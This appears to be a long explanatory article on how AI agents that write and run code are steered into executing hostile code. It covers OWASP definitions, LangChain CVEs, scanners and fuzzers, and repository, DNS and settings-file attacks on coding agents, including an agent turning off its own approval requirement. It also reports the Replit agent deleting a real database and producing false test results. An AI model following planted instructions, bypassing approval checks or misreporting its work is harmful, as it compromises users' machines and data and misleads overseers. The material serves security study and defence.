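# Unexpected code execution by AI agents that generate and run code

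## What is unexpected code execution in an AI agent?

Unexpected code execution is a security failure in which an AI agent runs code that its operator never meant it to run. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Many agents act by writing and running code, so running code is not itself the failure. The failure occurs when someone other than the operator controls what the code does, usually by planting text where the model will read it. OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, catalogues the problem as threat T11 in a guide to agentic threats and as ASI05 in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications.

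### How text becomes a running program

A language model only produces text. To turn one into an agent, developers run it in a loop. A program sends the model a task and a description of the available actions. The model replies with text that names an action, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the end of the text so far. The program then sends the longer text back to the model, and this repeats until the model produces an answer instead of an action. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), the guide that contains T11, adds planning and memory to this description, but the loop alone is enough to create the risk, because the result of each step becomes part of the model's next input, no matter who wrote it.

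An agent's actions can be limited to structured tool calls, in which the model gives the name of a predefined function and its arguments, and the surrounding program validates the call and runs it. In *Preventing Unexpected Code Execution in AI Agents*, the developer Velida describes a chatbot of this type that answers questions about his health data. Its twelve tools only fetch records. A tool that takes a date first checks that it has received one, so if the model puts a shell command in the date field, the tool returns an error without running the command.

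Actions can also be very broad. A shell is a program that takes a typed command and has the operating system carry it out, such as listing a folder, installing a package or deleting a disk's contents. An interpreter runs programs written in a language such as Python. Some agents have a shell or an interpreter as one of several tools. In a code-as-action design, the model acts only by writing programs for an interpreter. There is no equivalent of a date check here, because the argument is an entire program and almost any program is valid.

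Coding agents, which help developers write software, work at this wide end. In SecureWorld's *Your AI Coding Assistant Has Root Access*, a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, describes writing a plan for a new feature, after which the agent generates the code, saves it to disk and may then run it through bash, a common shell. *Takedown* (2025) distinguishes such agents from older autocomplete tools by their ability to carry out multi-step tasks without human intervention. It reports arbitrary code execution in five agents, achieved by combining weaknesses in individual components. People who never program also use AI that writes and runs code. BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, points out that anyone who has uploaded a CSV file (a spreadsheet saved as plain text) to ChatGPT and asked for statistics has used a code interpreter. The model writes Python to compute the figures,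 which is far more reliable than having it guess them.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a model receives its instructions and its data in one stream of text, and OWASP attributes the weakness to this lack of separation. The injection is indirect when it arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result, so the attacker never needs to interact with the agent directly. Remote code execution (RCE) is an attacker's ability to run code of their choice on a machine they do not control. In conventional software, an attacker who wants RCE has to find a bug that makes the computer run data as code, but an agent with an interpreter has a path from data to running code by design.

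### One hostile cell

Suppose a company runs an agent that summarises spreadsheets for its customers. When a customer uploads a file, the agent writes Python to compute totals and averages, an interpreter runs the code, and the customer gets a short written summary. The agent also has a database credential so that it can compare the new figures with the customer's past orders. No human reads the code before it runs, and the company accepts this.

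Then a customer uploads a file in which one cell of the comments column contains a sentence addressed to the model.

1. The upload succeeds. The file is a valid spreadsheet and the cell is ordinary text, with no formula or macro in it. A virus scanner has nothing to find.
2. To write code that fits the file, the model needs to know what the columns look like. The surrounding program therefore copies the headers and some sample rows into the prompt. The hostile cell now sits in the same stream of text as the company's own instructions.
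3. The model writes its Python. If the cell has influenced it as an instruction would, the program contains the usual totals plus a few lines that serve the attacker, for instance by using the credential to look up other customers' orders.
4. The surrounding program passes all of it to the interpreter. The interpreter has no information about where any line came from, and valid Python runs.
5. The extra lines run with everything the agent's process can reach, which includes the database. Their output returns to the model and may end up in the summary. The attacker is the customer, so the company itself delivers the stolen data.

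The attempt can fail at several of these points. The model may treat the cell as data and ignore it. The sample rows may not include the cell, though it can still reach the model if the generated code prints the comments column, because the loop feeds printed output back.

Security engineers call the place where untrusted data enters a program a source and the operation where it can do harm a sink. In the spreadsheet case, the cell is the source and the call to the interpreter is the sink. In older injection attacks, the hostile text itself usually travels from source to sink, so a defender can look for it at the sink. Here, the interpreter receives new code that the model wrote under the cell's influence, and that code may contain none of the attacker's text.

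Researchers have demonstrated something very close to the first four steps above. In March 2026 BeyondTrust disclosed an attack on Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter, a cloud service that runs Python for agents and chatbots. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, the attack starts with a CSV file containing embedded instructions, which take effect as an agent processes the file and prepares code. The researchers then extracted data through a gap in the service's network restrictions, which Amazon closed on 15 April. No customer is known to have lost data as a result of the demonstration.

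### OWASP's two definitions

In version 1.1 of its threats guide, from December 2025, OWASP gives T11 the name "Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks". The threat occurs when attackers exploit the execution of AI-generated code in agentic applications, which leads to unsafe code generation, privilege escalation (gaining rights beyond the ones granted) or direct compromise of a system. Three short scenarios go with the definition:

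- An attacker manipulates an agent that manages a company's servers into generating Terraform scripts, files from which a tool builds cloud infrastructure. Hidden commands in the scripts extract secrets and switch off logging.
- A workflow automation system executes malicious AI-generated scripts with backdoors in them. The scripts get past security validation and give the attacker control.
- An attacker words commands to an email agent ambiguously, so that it leaks sensitive messages over POP3, an old protocol for fetching mail.

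Each scenario is one sentence long and names no victim or real incident, so the scenarios are illustrations, not evidence. The email scenario also fits poorly because nobody in it writes or runs a program. It seems closer to abuse of a mail function than to an attack with code. OWASP may have included it because loose language turns into a command, but that is a broad reading of "code".

OWASP's older list for language-model applications already covered prompt injection and careless handling of model output. OWASP gives T11 a separate entry because an agent with tools can directly execute an unauthorised command or send data out. To counter the threat, OWASP recommends restricting, isolating and monitoring the code that agents generate.

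"Unexpected Code Execution (RCE)" is entry ASI05 in the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, dated 9 December 2025. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed to the list, and its review board included representatives of the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. The list is a considered expert consensus on the risks that worry practitioners, and it does not measure how often they occur.

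In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's two leaders, summarizes ASI05 as unsafe code generation, agent deserialization or shell execution, triggered by crafted prompts or poisoned inputs. His slides still carried the label "Release Candidate". (Deserialization means rebuilding program objects from stored or transmitted data, which in some formats can run code.) Velida's longer paraphrase describes attackers using an agent's code-generation features or embedded tools to escalate to remote code execution (RCE), misuse the local machine or exploit internal systems. Prompt injection, tool misuse and unsafe serialization can each turn text into unintended behaviour. The entry focuses on the outcome, which may be a compromised host or container (the isolated package in which a program runs), lasting access for the attacker, or an escape from the sandbox, the environment meant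 to limit what the code can access.

T11 defines the risk in terms of AI-generated code. ASI05 is worded more broadly, because an agent can also rebuild a poisoned object or run a downloaded script without its model writing any code. In Sotiropoulos's example of such a case, Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, visits an attacker-controlled web page during a routine task. It follows instructions on the page to download and run a script. The attacker's commands run inside the agent's container, then exploit misconfigurations to escape and run on the host machine.

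### When running code is the agent's job

"Unexpected" is an odd word for the spreadsheet case, because the company installed an interpreter to run the model's code, and every component worked as specified. An engineer who compared the hostile program with an innocent one line by line might struggle to tell which was hostile without knowing the task.

Part of the difference is who chose the code. Ordinarily, the company sets the task, the customer supplies data and the model writes the Python. In the attack, the customer's data also set part of the task. *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, by NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, concludes that if a model takes instructions from untrusted input, the application should treat the code it produces as untrusted. By that standard, the Python was untrusted on ordinary days too.

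The permissions that code runs with matter as much as who wrote it. The customer has no right to query the order database, but the agent does, and the generated code inherits the agent's rights. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a program that a less privileged user manipulates into using its privileges on their behalf. Without the database credential, hostile code in the interpreter could still spoil the summary or waste computing time, but it could no longer use that credential to read the order history. Real deployments often grant broad access instead. SecureWorld's *Popular AI Sandbox Has a Backdoor* reports that Amazon's starter kit for the AgentCore interpreter came with a default role that granted full read access to file storage, full access to a database service and unrestricted access to the service that stores passwords and keys.

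What the operator meant to allow is the hardest part to determine. Velida's health chatbot has an explicit list of twelve permitted functions in version-controlled source code, and adding another requires a review. The spreadsheet company has no comparable record. It technically permits any Python code but intends the agent to run only code that summarises the given file. Amazon called the permissions in its starter kit intentional, so a developer who accepts the default has formally granted access they may never have thought about.

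No list of dangerous functions can define unexpected code execution, because the same code can be expected in one case and unexpected in another. A query that reads every customer's orders is routine if the finance director asked for it, but a breach if the agent ran it because of instructions in a spreadsheet cell. Any definition has to refer to what the operator intended, and operators rarely record that anywhere a program could check.

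A model can also run damaging code without anyone directing it to. The standard example is an incident at Replit, a company whose coding agent builds software from plain-language requests. According to OWASP, the agent hallucinated a fake database, deleted the real one and produced false test results that hid the failure. OWASP's material is inconsistent about how to classify the incident. The threats guide lists it under supply-chain attacks, although its account mentions no compromised supplier, while Sotiropoulos uses it to illustrate "Rogue Agents", ASI10. *OWASP ASI05*, from the security vendor PointGuard AI, includes hallucinated code with hidden malicious logic among the patterns of ASI05, which would bring at least some unprompted errors into that category.

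It is better to distinguish harmful code that an attacker steers the agent into writing from harmful code the model writes by mistake, even though isolation limits the damage from both. If an agent mistakenly writes a destructive command once in ten thousand runs, its operator can estimate the expected damage and may accept it. An attacker will keep adjusting an input, and if some wording produces the same command, will use it deliberately when it does the most damage. A low error rate in normal use is therefore weak evidence of safety under attack.

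### Where the neighbouring categories begin

Much of the overlap in OWASP's lists comes from mixing ways to attack a system, such as prompt injection and supply-chain compromise, with the results of an attack, such as unexpected code execution. For example, SecureWorld lists prompt injection and a supply-chain attack among the ways the BeyondTrust team could get Amazon's interpreter to run code of its choosing.

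In daily practice, misuse of a legitimate tool is the threat closest to unexpected code execution. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker manipulates a booking system's function call so that it reserves 500 seats instead of one. The attacker changes only a number, and the code that runs is the operator's own. Asking whether the attacker chose the arguments or the program sorts most cases well, but this test fails for shells, where the argument is a program. For example, one injection in OWASP's guide leads an agent to run a malicious command through its shell tool. The guide lists it under tool misuse, but it would fit equally well under T11.

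In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker tampers with the agent's own components before any user gives it work. OWASP's example is Amazon Q, a coding agent that developers install in the editor VS Code. An attacker added a prompt to the project's public code repository with instructions to wipe the user's system to a near-factory state. Amazon unknowingly published it in version 1.84.0, and it affected thousands of developers before anyone caught it. The prompt failed to execute as intended, but if it had worked, it would have caused unexpected code execution through the supply chain. The spreadsheet company would therefore need to check updates to the agent as well as customer uploads, since a poisoned update could compromise it even if it inspected every upload.

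Improper output handling is the related category that is hardest to distinguish from unexpected code execution. Sotiropoulos, summarising the 2025 list for language-model applications, describes it as inadequate validation of a model's output before other software uses it. The consequences range from cross-site scripting, in which hostile script runs in a reader's browser, to RCE. PandasAI, a library that turns questions about a table into Python and runs the result, shows the overlap. NVIDIA's red team found that the library filtered the generated code for dangerous operations, but that an attacker could bypass the filter by calling functions in unvetted libraries that the trusted ones had imported. The flaw is listed in the public register of vulnerabilities as CVE-2024-12366.

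That example is nearly the same as the spreadsheet agent, but without the loop, since one question leads to one program and one run. Improper output handling and unexpected code execution describe the same event. The older category, improper output handling, places the fault in the software that accepted the model's text without checking it, whereas ASI05 focuses on the agent and what the attacker gained. The two also share remedies. The first ASI05 guideline that Velida quotes is to follow the existing advice on output handling.

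OWASP (2026) issued a new Top 10 for language-model applications on 3 August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection is first and the older category, improper output handling, is now last. Improper output handling had been fifth, and no other category fell as far, according to the security company Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. The flaw and its remedy seem unchanged. The software vendor Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* describes the flaw as insufficient validation of output before it goes to another system, and the remedy as treating all model output as untrusted input.

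The most serious output-handling failures may have moved to the agentic Top 10, which seems at least as likely to explain the drop as a decline in the problem itself. Invicti notes that one of the revised entries now refers readers to that list for cases where the model is an actor and not merely a component. Excessive agency, the risk of giving a model too many functions, permissions or too much autonomy, also rose from sixth to third in the same edition. In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, written for the network company Akamai, Meiri (2026) attributes the reordering to incident data and deployment trends, which could also fit a decline in the problem. If the failures have moved, a team that checks a code-running agent against the language-model list alone would find one of its most pressing risks in tenth place.

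## How does an attacker's text reach a shell or interpreter?

An attacker's text usually reaches a shell or interpreter through the model's reply, which the surrounding program passes to a function that executes it. Agent developers often include such a function on purpose, so anyone searching agent software for dangerous routes has to work out which ones an outsider can influence.

### The early LangChain cases

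The best-known early examples, from 2023, are two components of LangChain, a library for building applications on language models. LLMMathChain answered arithmetic questions. Because models of the time calculated badly, it asked the model to translate each question into Python, ran the code and returned the result. PALChain did much the same for word problems. Both passed the model's reply directly to `exec`, a Python function that runs any text as a program, so anyone who could ask a question could also ask for a program that did something other than arithmetic. The flaws are registered as CVE-2023-29374 (LLMMathChain) and CVE-2023-36258 (PALChain), and *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) gives each a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

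LangChain's first fixes left both components vulnerable. In LLMMathChain, LangChain replaced `exec` with numexpr, a library for numerical expressions, but numexpr's evaluation function could also run Python, which led to CVE-2023-39631. In PALChain, LangChain added a check that rejected programs containing known dangerous calls. Researchers bypassed the check (CVE-2023-44467), and after LangChain extended it, they bypassed it again (CVE-2024-27444). All five entries are among 35 known vulnerabilities that He, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled in *TaintP2X* to test detection tools.

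In the original LangChain code, the model call and the `exec` call were almost side by side. Most agents are much larger, which makes them tedious to search by hand.

### Where the trail breaks

Taint tracking is the standard method for finding such routes automatically. The analyst lists a program's sources and sinks. A tool then marks the untrusted data from each source and follows it through assignments and function calls. If marked data reaches a sink without passing a check that makes it safe, the tool reports a path. In a web shop, for instance, one line of code reads a search term from a form, another joins it to a database query, and a third runs the query. All three steps are visible in the program's code.

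A model call removes one of those links. The program sends a prompt, often to another company's server, and gets back a new string, but no line of code shows how the reply depends on the prompt. A tool that treats the reply as clean will miss LLMMathChain and similar cases, while one that treats every reply as hostile will flag programs whose prompts no outsider can influence. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) sums up earlier studies as evidence that models may become a new source of untrusted input for existing sinks in software.

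A scanner that reads only source code can lose track of an attacker's text a second time, after the model replies. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, found an example in a popular open-source agent, whose developers have since patched it. One of the agent's three tools searched documents after a permission check. When a user's request went into the prompt, the model replied with the name of the search tool and an argument that repeated some of the user's words. The agent looked up the name in its list of tools and called that tool's general-purpose `run` method. If the argument contained a certain keyword, the tool passed part of it to `eval`, which evaluates any Python expression. The scanner has trouble connecting the call to `run` with the search tool's code because the model supplies the tool's name only while the program is running.

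LLMSmith, an early scanner for this kind of flaw, had both problems. As Tong Liu, Deng and colleagues describe in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (2024), it looks for chains of function calls that lead from something a user can reach to something that executes code, then tests them with prepared prompts. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) reports the results of what appears to be the preprint: 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks, 12 of them RCE, and flaws in 17 of 51 applications. The problem was therefore not confined to LangChain. But when Liu and colleagues ran LLMSmith on 20 agents, it produced 332 false alarms and 10 real findings. It matched functions by name and could not tell whether a user controlled the text that reached the sink. It also missed 25 real flaws, nine because of indirect calls like the one above and 16 because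 it recognised only three functions as sinks.

General-purpose scanners also perform poorly. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two widely used ones, Semgrep and CodeQL, on 217 published flaws in OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its user's own computer with access to the shell, files and stored passwords. Semgrep detected 21.7% of the flaws and CodeQL 13.8%. On the whole OpenClaw repository, 21 of CodeQL's 104 standard queries had not finished after four hours, including the one for command injection. The rules in these scanners mostly describe web applications, where untrusted data arrives in a request from a browser. The scanners' inability to trace data through the model can't explain all of the poor result, since many of the OpenClaw flaws are failures to check who is making a request and do not involve a model's reply.

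### Putting the trail back together

The simplest fix is to start tracking data at the model's reply. TaintP2X, a scanner by He and colleagues, does this and doesn't model how the reply depends on the prompt. Its list of sources begins with 97 library functions that return text from a model. Developers often wrap these in their own functions, so a language model, DeepSeek-V3, reads the surrounding code and adds the wrappers to the list. The scanner then traces data forwards from the sources and backwards from 236 dangerous functions, and keeps the paths where the two traces meet.

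On its own, this produces many false alarms. In a test on 4,772 code repositories, it gave 263 candidate paths, of which 95 were real. DeepSeek-V3 therefore also removes paths where the developer wrote the entire prompt in advance and paths where a check along the way makes the data safe. That left 114 candidates, 78 of them real, so the share of false alarms fell from 64% to 32%. This step also removed some real paths, but it is unclear how many. The published table lists four, while the drop from 95 to 78 suggests 17.

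Agent Audit, the scanner from Zhang and colleagues, also treats model replies as a source but only follows data within a single function. This makes it fast (under a second for 22,000 lines of Python), but it misses any path that crosses from one function to another. It gives each finding a confidence score, which starts at 0.90 inside a function that the model can call as a tool and at 0.55 elsewhere. A recognised safety check multiplies the score by 0.20. The recognised checks include `isinstance`, which tests a value's type. If a tool function confirms that its input is a string and then passes it to `eval`, the finding's score could drop to 0.18, below the 0.30 at which Agent Audit hides a finding, even though the check does not make the string safe to run.

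The other approach is to run the agent and watch. Fuzzing means feeding a program many varied inputs to see what goes wrong, and AgentFuzz, the tool from Liu and colleagues, adapts it to agents in roughly this way:

1. It scans the source code for chains of calls that end at a sink.
2. A language model reads the names of the classes and methods in each chain and writes an ordinary-sounding request that should make the agent use them.
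3. AgentFuzz sends the request and records how close the agent came to the sink and how well the request fitted the tool's purpose.
4. If the agent picked the wrong tool, AgentFuzz rewords the request. If a condition in the code blocked the way, it works out which value would satisfy the condition, finds the part of the request that ended up in the tool's argument and changes that part.
5. Once a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless piece of test code and checks that it arrives.

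AgentFuzz directly observes how the reply depends on the prompt. But the fourth step relies on the model copying some of the user's words into the argument, since AgentFuzz locates them by finding the longest stretch of text that the prompt and the argument share. This suits the document-search flaw very well but seems less suited to the spreadsheet agent, where the model writes a new program that may contain none of the attacker's words.

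AgentFuzz also sends one request at a time, but some routes need several steps. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built on Claude Opus 4.6 that draws a graph of an agent's components, the weaknesses in each and the defences between them. The tool picks paths through the graph from an entry point to a dangerous operation, and for each path it writes a conversation of up to five turns meant to lead the agent along it. It counts a finding only if the agent performs the forbidden action. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) also looks for flaws that span several tools.

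### What the searches found

| Study and tool | Software searched | Findings | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, AgentFuzz | 20 open-source agents with a web interface | 34 vulnerabilities in 14 agents | None |
| He and colleagues, TaintP2X | 4,772 open-source repositories | 101 paths in 75 repositories; developers confirmed 7 | 36 of 114 alarms in the test described above |
| Zhang and colleagues, Agent Audit | 22 code samples with 42 known flaws | 40 of the 42 | 6 |
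| Lv and colleagues, AgentLens | 5 open-source coding agents | 44 vulnerabilities from 70 candidate paths | None reported after validation |

The AgentFuzz result is the most convincing of these because Liu and colleagues replaced the harmless test code with hostile code and got all 34 flaws to work. For 14 of them, they first had to get the model to ignore its instructions, and for five they had to bypass restrictions on the code itself. They were struck by how often developers had tried to secure an agent through instructions to the model. For example, the prompt for TaskWeaver, a Microsoft agent, included an instruction to reject risky requests where an ordinary check in code would have worked. Liu and colleagues report that 23 of the findings had CVE numbers by the time of publication.

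The claim that AgentFuzz found 97% of the flaws deserves less trust, because the list of 35 flaws behind that percentage consists almost entirely of AgentFuzz's own findings. A spot check of 83 places in the code that AgentFuzz had passed as safe is a better indication. One was vulnerable, in an agent that stored the attacker's text and ran it only in a later exchange. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws among the 828 dangerous calls in the 20 agents, although one case is too few for a reliable estimate.

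AgentFuzz found flaws in 70% of the agents it tested, while TaintP2X reported paths in under 2% of its repositories. Neither figure was meant to measure how common the problem is, and the two samples were chosen differently. AgentFuzz deliberately chose agents that anyone with access to a web page could talk to. TaintP2X included any GitHub repository with at least 50 stars (a rough measure of popularity) that contained both a model call and a dangerous function, whether or not the two were connected. TaintP2X also misses some flaws. It found 27 of the 35 known vulnerabilities in its test set, compared with 17 for LLMSmith and seven for AgentFuzz, though many of the misses by those two were in programs they could not analyse at all. Developers confirmed seven of the 101 findings, but the number of real flaws is probably higher, since a developer who never answers a report has not refuted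 it.

Agent Audit found 40 of 42 flaws in a benchmark that its own developers wrote, but only 19 of the 42 concern injection or code execution. The rest are problems such as exposed passwords and careless configuration. The tool did much worse when Lv and colleagues tested it. On Langflow, a program for building agents, it found no flaw that they could confirm, while AgentFuzz found three and AgentLens 11. On Aider, a coding agent, it found three, AgentFuzz none and AgentLens eight. One of its mistakes was to report dummy keys in test files as leaked credentials. Lv and colleagues built AgentLens, so their comparison is hardly neutral, and it covers only two programs, but it fits the general pattern that scanners perform best on the code their developers had in mind.

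AgentLens defines vulnerability broadly. Of its 12 findings with public CVE numbers, two concern agents that write insecure database code because a project's coding standard requires it, and a third concerns a login code sent over an unencrypted connection. These flaws are worth fixing, but they don't involve an attacker's code running on the agent's machine, so the 44 isn't a count of such cases. The best evidence for the method is a separate test on 20 known OpenClaw flaws, where AgentLens found 15 with no false alarms. Without the graph and the staged conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 found none in one attempt and two in each of two others.

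### Which flaws need the model?

In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) tried to separate vulnerabilities that exist only because a model is involved from flaws that could occur in any program, such as sending a login code unencrypted. They collected 2,888 published vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components of AI systems, and five researchers read the descriptions, demonstrations and patches. They set aside 2,772 as unrelated to language models. Of the remaining 116, which make up a dataset called LiLCVE, 41 need the model to do something before the attack can work. The other 75 are in software around a model, but an attacker can exploit them without it. In a typical case, a library runs code hidden in a model file when it loads the file, before anyone has written a prompt.

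Of the 41 cases, 20 are of the LangChain type, in which the program runs code or an expression that the model wrote. Seven involve database queries written by the model, seven involve the model picking a tool or filling in its arguments, and seven arise when software displays or parses a reply. Slightly over half of the 41 are rated "critical". That makes sense given how many involve code execution, but the share may also be inflated, because all the cases come from public vulnerability records, where a flaw that lets a stranger run code is more likely to appear than a minor one.

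Ma and colleagues then tested whether AI could repair the flaws, pairing five repair tools with four models. They counted a repair as successful only if it stopped every test attack and left the software's normal functions working. The tests replayed fixed hostile replies instead of calling a live model, which seems fair because a proper fix has to work whatever the model writes. On average, the pairings repaired 25.8% of the flaws that need the model, 10.8 percentage points below their average for the other 75 flaws.

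The average combines very different results. It includes GPT-4o, an old model, which never got above 15% on the 41. The best pairing, the repair tool OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, fixed 22 of the 41 (54%) and 42 of the 75 (56%), so it had almost no gap. It fixed 15 of the 20 cases where the program ran generated code. A call to `exec` is easy to find, and the fix is fairly clear. It fixed only two of seven cases involving generated database queries and two of seven involving tool choices.

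A failed AI repair in LlamaIndex, a library that connects models to data, shows why those cases are hard. The library ran the model's database queries directly, so an attacker could use ATTACH, a legitimate database command, to create files anywhere on the machine. The AI's repair blocked any query containing certain dangerous words, including harmless queries with "attach" in a column name, for example. LlamaIndex's developers instead used a database permission feature that refuses the action however the query is worded. LangChain had made a similar mistake with PALChain when it tried to recognise bad programs by their text. The human fixes for these 41 flaws are also longer, with a median of 43 changed lines against 14 for the others, so part of the difficulty may be that there is more to get right.

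### Commands that start without the model

An attacker who can't influence the model's reply may still be able to start a program through the agent's own software, which loads add-ons, launches tools and accepts instructions from other programs. Zhang and colleagues, in their audit of OpenClaw, call this software the runtime and note that all of it runs with the user's full privileges. A loader might run an add-on's setup code before the permission check, which is a flaw even if the add-on is harmless and the model behaves correctly. MetaGPT, one of the agents that Lv and colleagues tested, imported Python files from its working folder without isolating them, so a file that an attacker had planted there could run on import.

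An attacker can also get in through the agent's control interface. If an agent takes instructions over a network without checking who sent them, a stranger can use its tools directly, without having to trick the model with a prompt. Of the 446 OpenClaw flaws in the audit, 77 were ways to bypass an authorisation check and 30 were command injection. Not all of the 77 led to code execution, but they show how much of an agent's security depends on access checks that have nothing to do with the language model.

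The audit's own scanner, ClawAudit, adds rules for this machinery to Semgrep and CodeQL. A typical rule looks for a risky operation with no protective check in the same function. Zhang and colleagues wrote the rules from flaws published before April 2026 and tested them on the 217 published afterwards. Detection rose to 66.8% with Semgrep and 75.1% with CodeQL. However, the scoring was lenient, because any alarm in a file that the developers later changed to fix the flaw counted as a detection, even if it pointed at something else. Each version of ClawAudit raised about 3,500 alarms or more on the current OpenClaw code, and a scanner that raises so many will flag some of the right files by chance. When the researchers checked 25 alarms from each version, three in each batch matched the rule's pattern. A developer would therefore have to read about eight alarms to find one match, and then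 check whether anyone could exploit it. ClawAudit is more useful for listing code to review in a security audit than as an automatic gate, and Zhang and colleagues take roughly the same view.

Configuration files are harder still to judge, because some of them exist to start programs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface that connects agents to tools and data, lets a tool run as a process on the user's machine. The configuration names a command, and the agent's host program runs it and exchanges messages with the new process over standard input and output. Anyone who can write that entry can choose what runs. If only the user can edit the file, the command is the user's decision and there is nothing to fix. If a web form, an installer or the agent itself can write to the file, an outsider's text may end up in the command without passing through a model's reply, and a scanner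 that starts tracing at the reply will miss it.

Agent Audit reads MCP configuration files and flags, for example, tool servers that come from an unverified source, run without a sandbox or can reach too much of the file system. All six of its false alarms on its own benchmark came from safe settings in these files. This is not very surprising, because the same setting can be safe or unsafe depending on who wrote it, which the file doesn't record.

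## How can a repository or issue make a coding agent run hostile code?

A coding agent reads strangers' text and runs commands as part of its normal work, so an attacker only has to write text that leads it to run a harmful command. When a developer downloads an open-source project and asks an agent to get it running, the agent reads the setup notes, installs the packages the project needs and runs the tests. Packages can run scripts during installation and tests are programs, so other people's code runs on the machine even when nobody is attacking it. The spreadsheet agent could have done most of its job in an interpreter with no network connection, but a coding agent needs a network to download packages and a shell to do much of what developers want from it.

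The agent also tends to run under the developer's account, so on a laptop it can usually read whatever the developer can, including server login keys, cloud credentials and unrelated projects. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) divides the use of AI in programming into six levels of autonomy, L0 to L5, and identifies the steps to L3 and L4 as especially important for security. At L3, the agent starts to run commands itself, so a flaw can affect the developer's machine. At L4, a human approves only the finished result, so a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone has reviewed the work. The levels describe how people use an agent, so the same product can work at L2 for one developer and at L4 for another.

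In the known attacks, the hostile text is in the project's own files, in something a setup step downloads, in a configuration file that another program acts on, or in an issue or error report.

### Instructions in the project's own files

AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on developers who ask Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to review someone else's library for security problems. The attacker controls the library's source code and spreads instructions to the model across it. The agent reads these instructions along with the code and runs the attacker's commands. On a developer's own machine, those commands would normally have the developer's full access.

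The attack worked with the agents as installed, on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 and on GPT-5.5, but only in a mode where the agent runs commands without asking the developer about each one. Removing plugins, tool servers and configuration files would not have helped, because the attack needed none of them. The brief, which AppSec Santa (2026) dates to 8 July 2026, presents a proof of concept. No criminal use is known, and neither is any fix specific to this attack. A fix may be hard to write because the model followed text that it should have treated as material for review, which leaves no faulty parser or missing check to repair.

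A hostile file can trigger an attack without the victim opening it. In one attack from *Takedown*, the study of coding agents, the attacker controlled a submodule, a separate repository included in the victim's project, and put instructions in the name of a file. The agent sent the model a list of the project's files with every task, so the model received the instructions whatever the developer asked for. The model's output also determined whether a command needed the developer's approval. The instructions in the file name made the model mark the attacker's command as needing none, and the agent ran it. The vendor had received a report of the approval flaw by publication, but the study lists no fix.

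### Setup steps that download the hostile part

An agent can read every file in a repository and still miss the attacker's code because the code isn't there yet. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a demonstration of this for 0DIN, a Mozilla network that looks for security flaws in AI systems. The attacker controls a public repository and an entry in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses, where domain owners can also store free text.

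In one example, the repository contained a Python package that raised an error until someone ran its setup command. Claude Code, asked only to get the project running, installed the package, hit the error and ran the command recommended in the message. The command started a script that looked up the attacker's DNS entry and ran the text it found there as a shell command. The text opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's machine. The developer saw two lines of output about a platform starting up.

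The attacker then had the developer's privileges and access to every password and key in the environment (the settings the operating system passes to each program). They could also have added their own login key to get back in later. Hall and Engelbrecht report a demonstration with no victims. They don't say how often the attack succeeds or mention any change by Anthropic.

Their claim that no scanner or human reviewer would ever catch the attack is overstated. The repository doesn't contain the attacker's final command, but it does contain the script that fetches and runs it. A scanner could flag scripts that run downloaded text, but it would also flag many legitimate installers, which work in much the same way. A reviewer who found the line would therefore know that the project runs something unseen, but not what it runs. Checking the DNS entry as well would help only until the attacker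 changed it. The attacker can keep harmless text there during the review and replace it afterwards without changing the repository.

Plugin4Shell, a supply-chain flaw in four coding agents, has the same gap between review and use. It let attackers replace a plugin's code after someone had approved it, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*.

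The 0DIN attack also differs from most prompt injection in that the repository doesn't need to contain anything that looks like an order to the model. The setup notes and error message are typical of legitimate projects, so a filter for suspicious instructions would find little. A person who followed the notes by hand would be just as compromised, but an agent runs the script without giving a cautious person a chance to open it first.

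Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* repeats 0DIN's main recommendation that an agent should show what a command will actually run, not just the command itself. For this attack, the agent would have to open the script, fetch the DNS text, display it and then run that same copy, because a second lookup could return different text.

### Configuration files that another program executes

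Coding agents routinely edit project files, and most of the agents in *Takedown* could do so without asking. But some of those files control what other programs run. The MCP configuration file from the previous section, for example, contains the startup commands for tool servers.

One agent in the study kept the file containing its tool server's startup command inside the project and did not restrict writes to it. An attacker who controlled some of the text the agent read could therefore get the agent to replace that command with the attacker's own. The edit doesn't run the command, so a monitor that watches for dangerous commands detects only a change to a text file. The attacker's command runs with the developer's privileges when the agent next starts the tool server.

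A second agent stored its approval setting in the project folder. Here the attacker needed only a public web page, and the attack went as follows:

1. The developer has the agent fetch the page, which contains the attacker's instructions.
2. The agent edits its own settings file and turns off the requirement to ask before acting. Since the file is in the project folder, the agent doesn't ask about this edit either.
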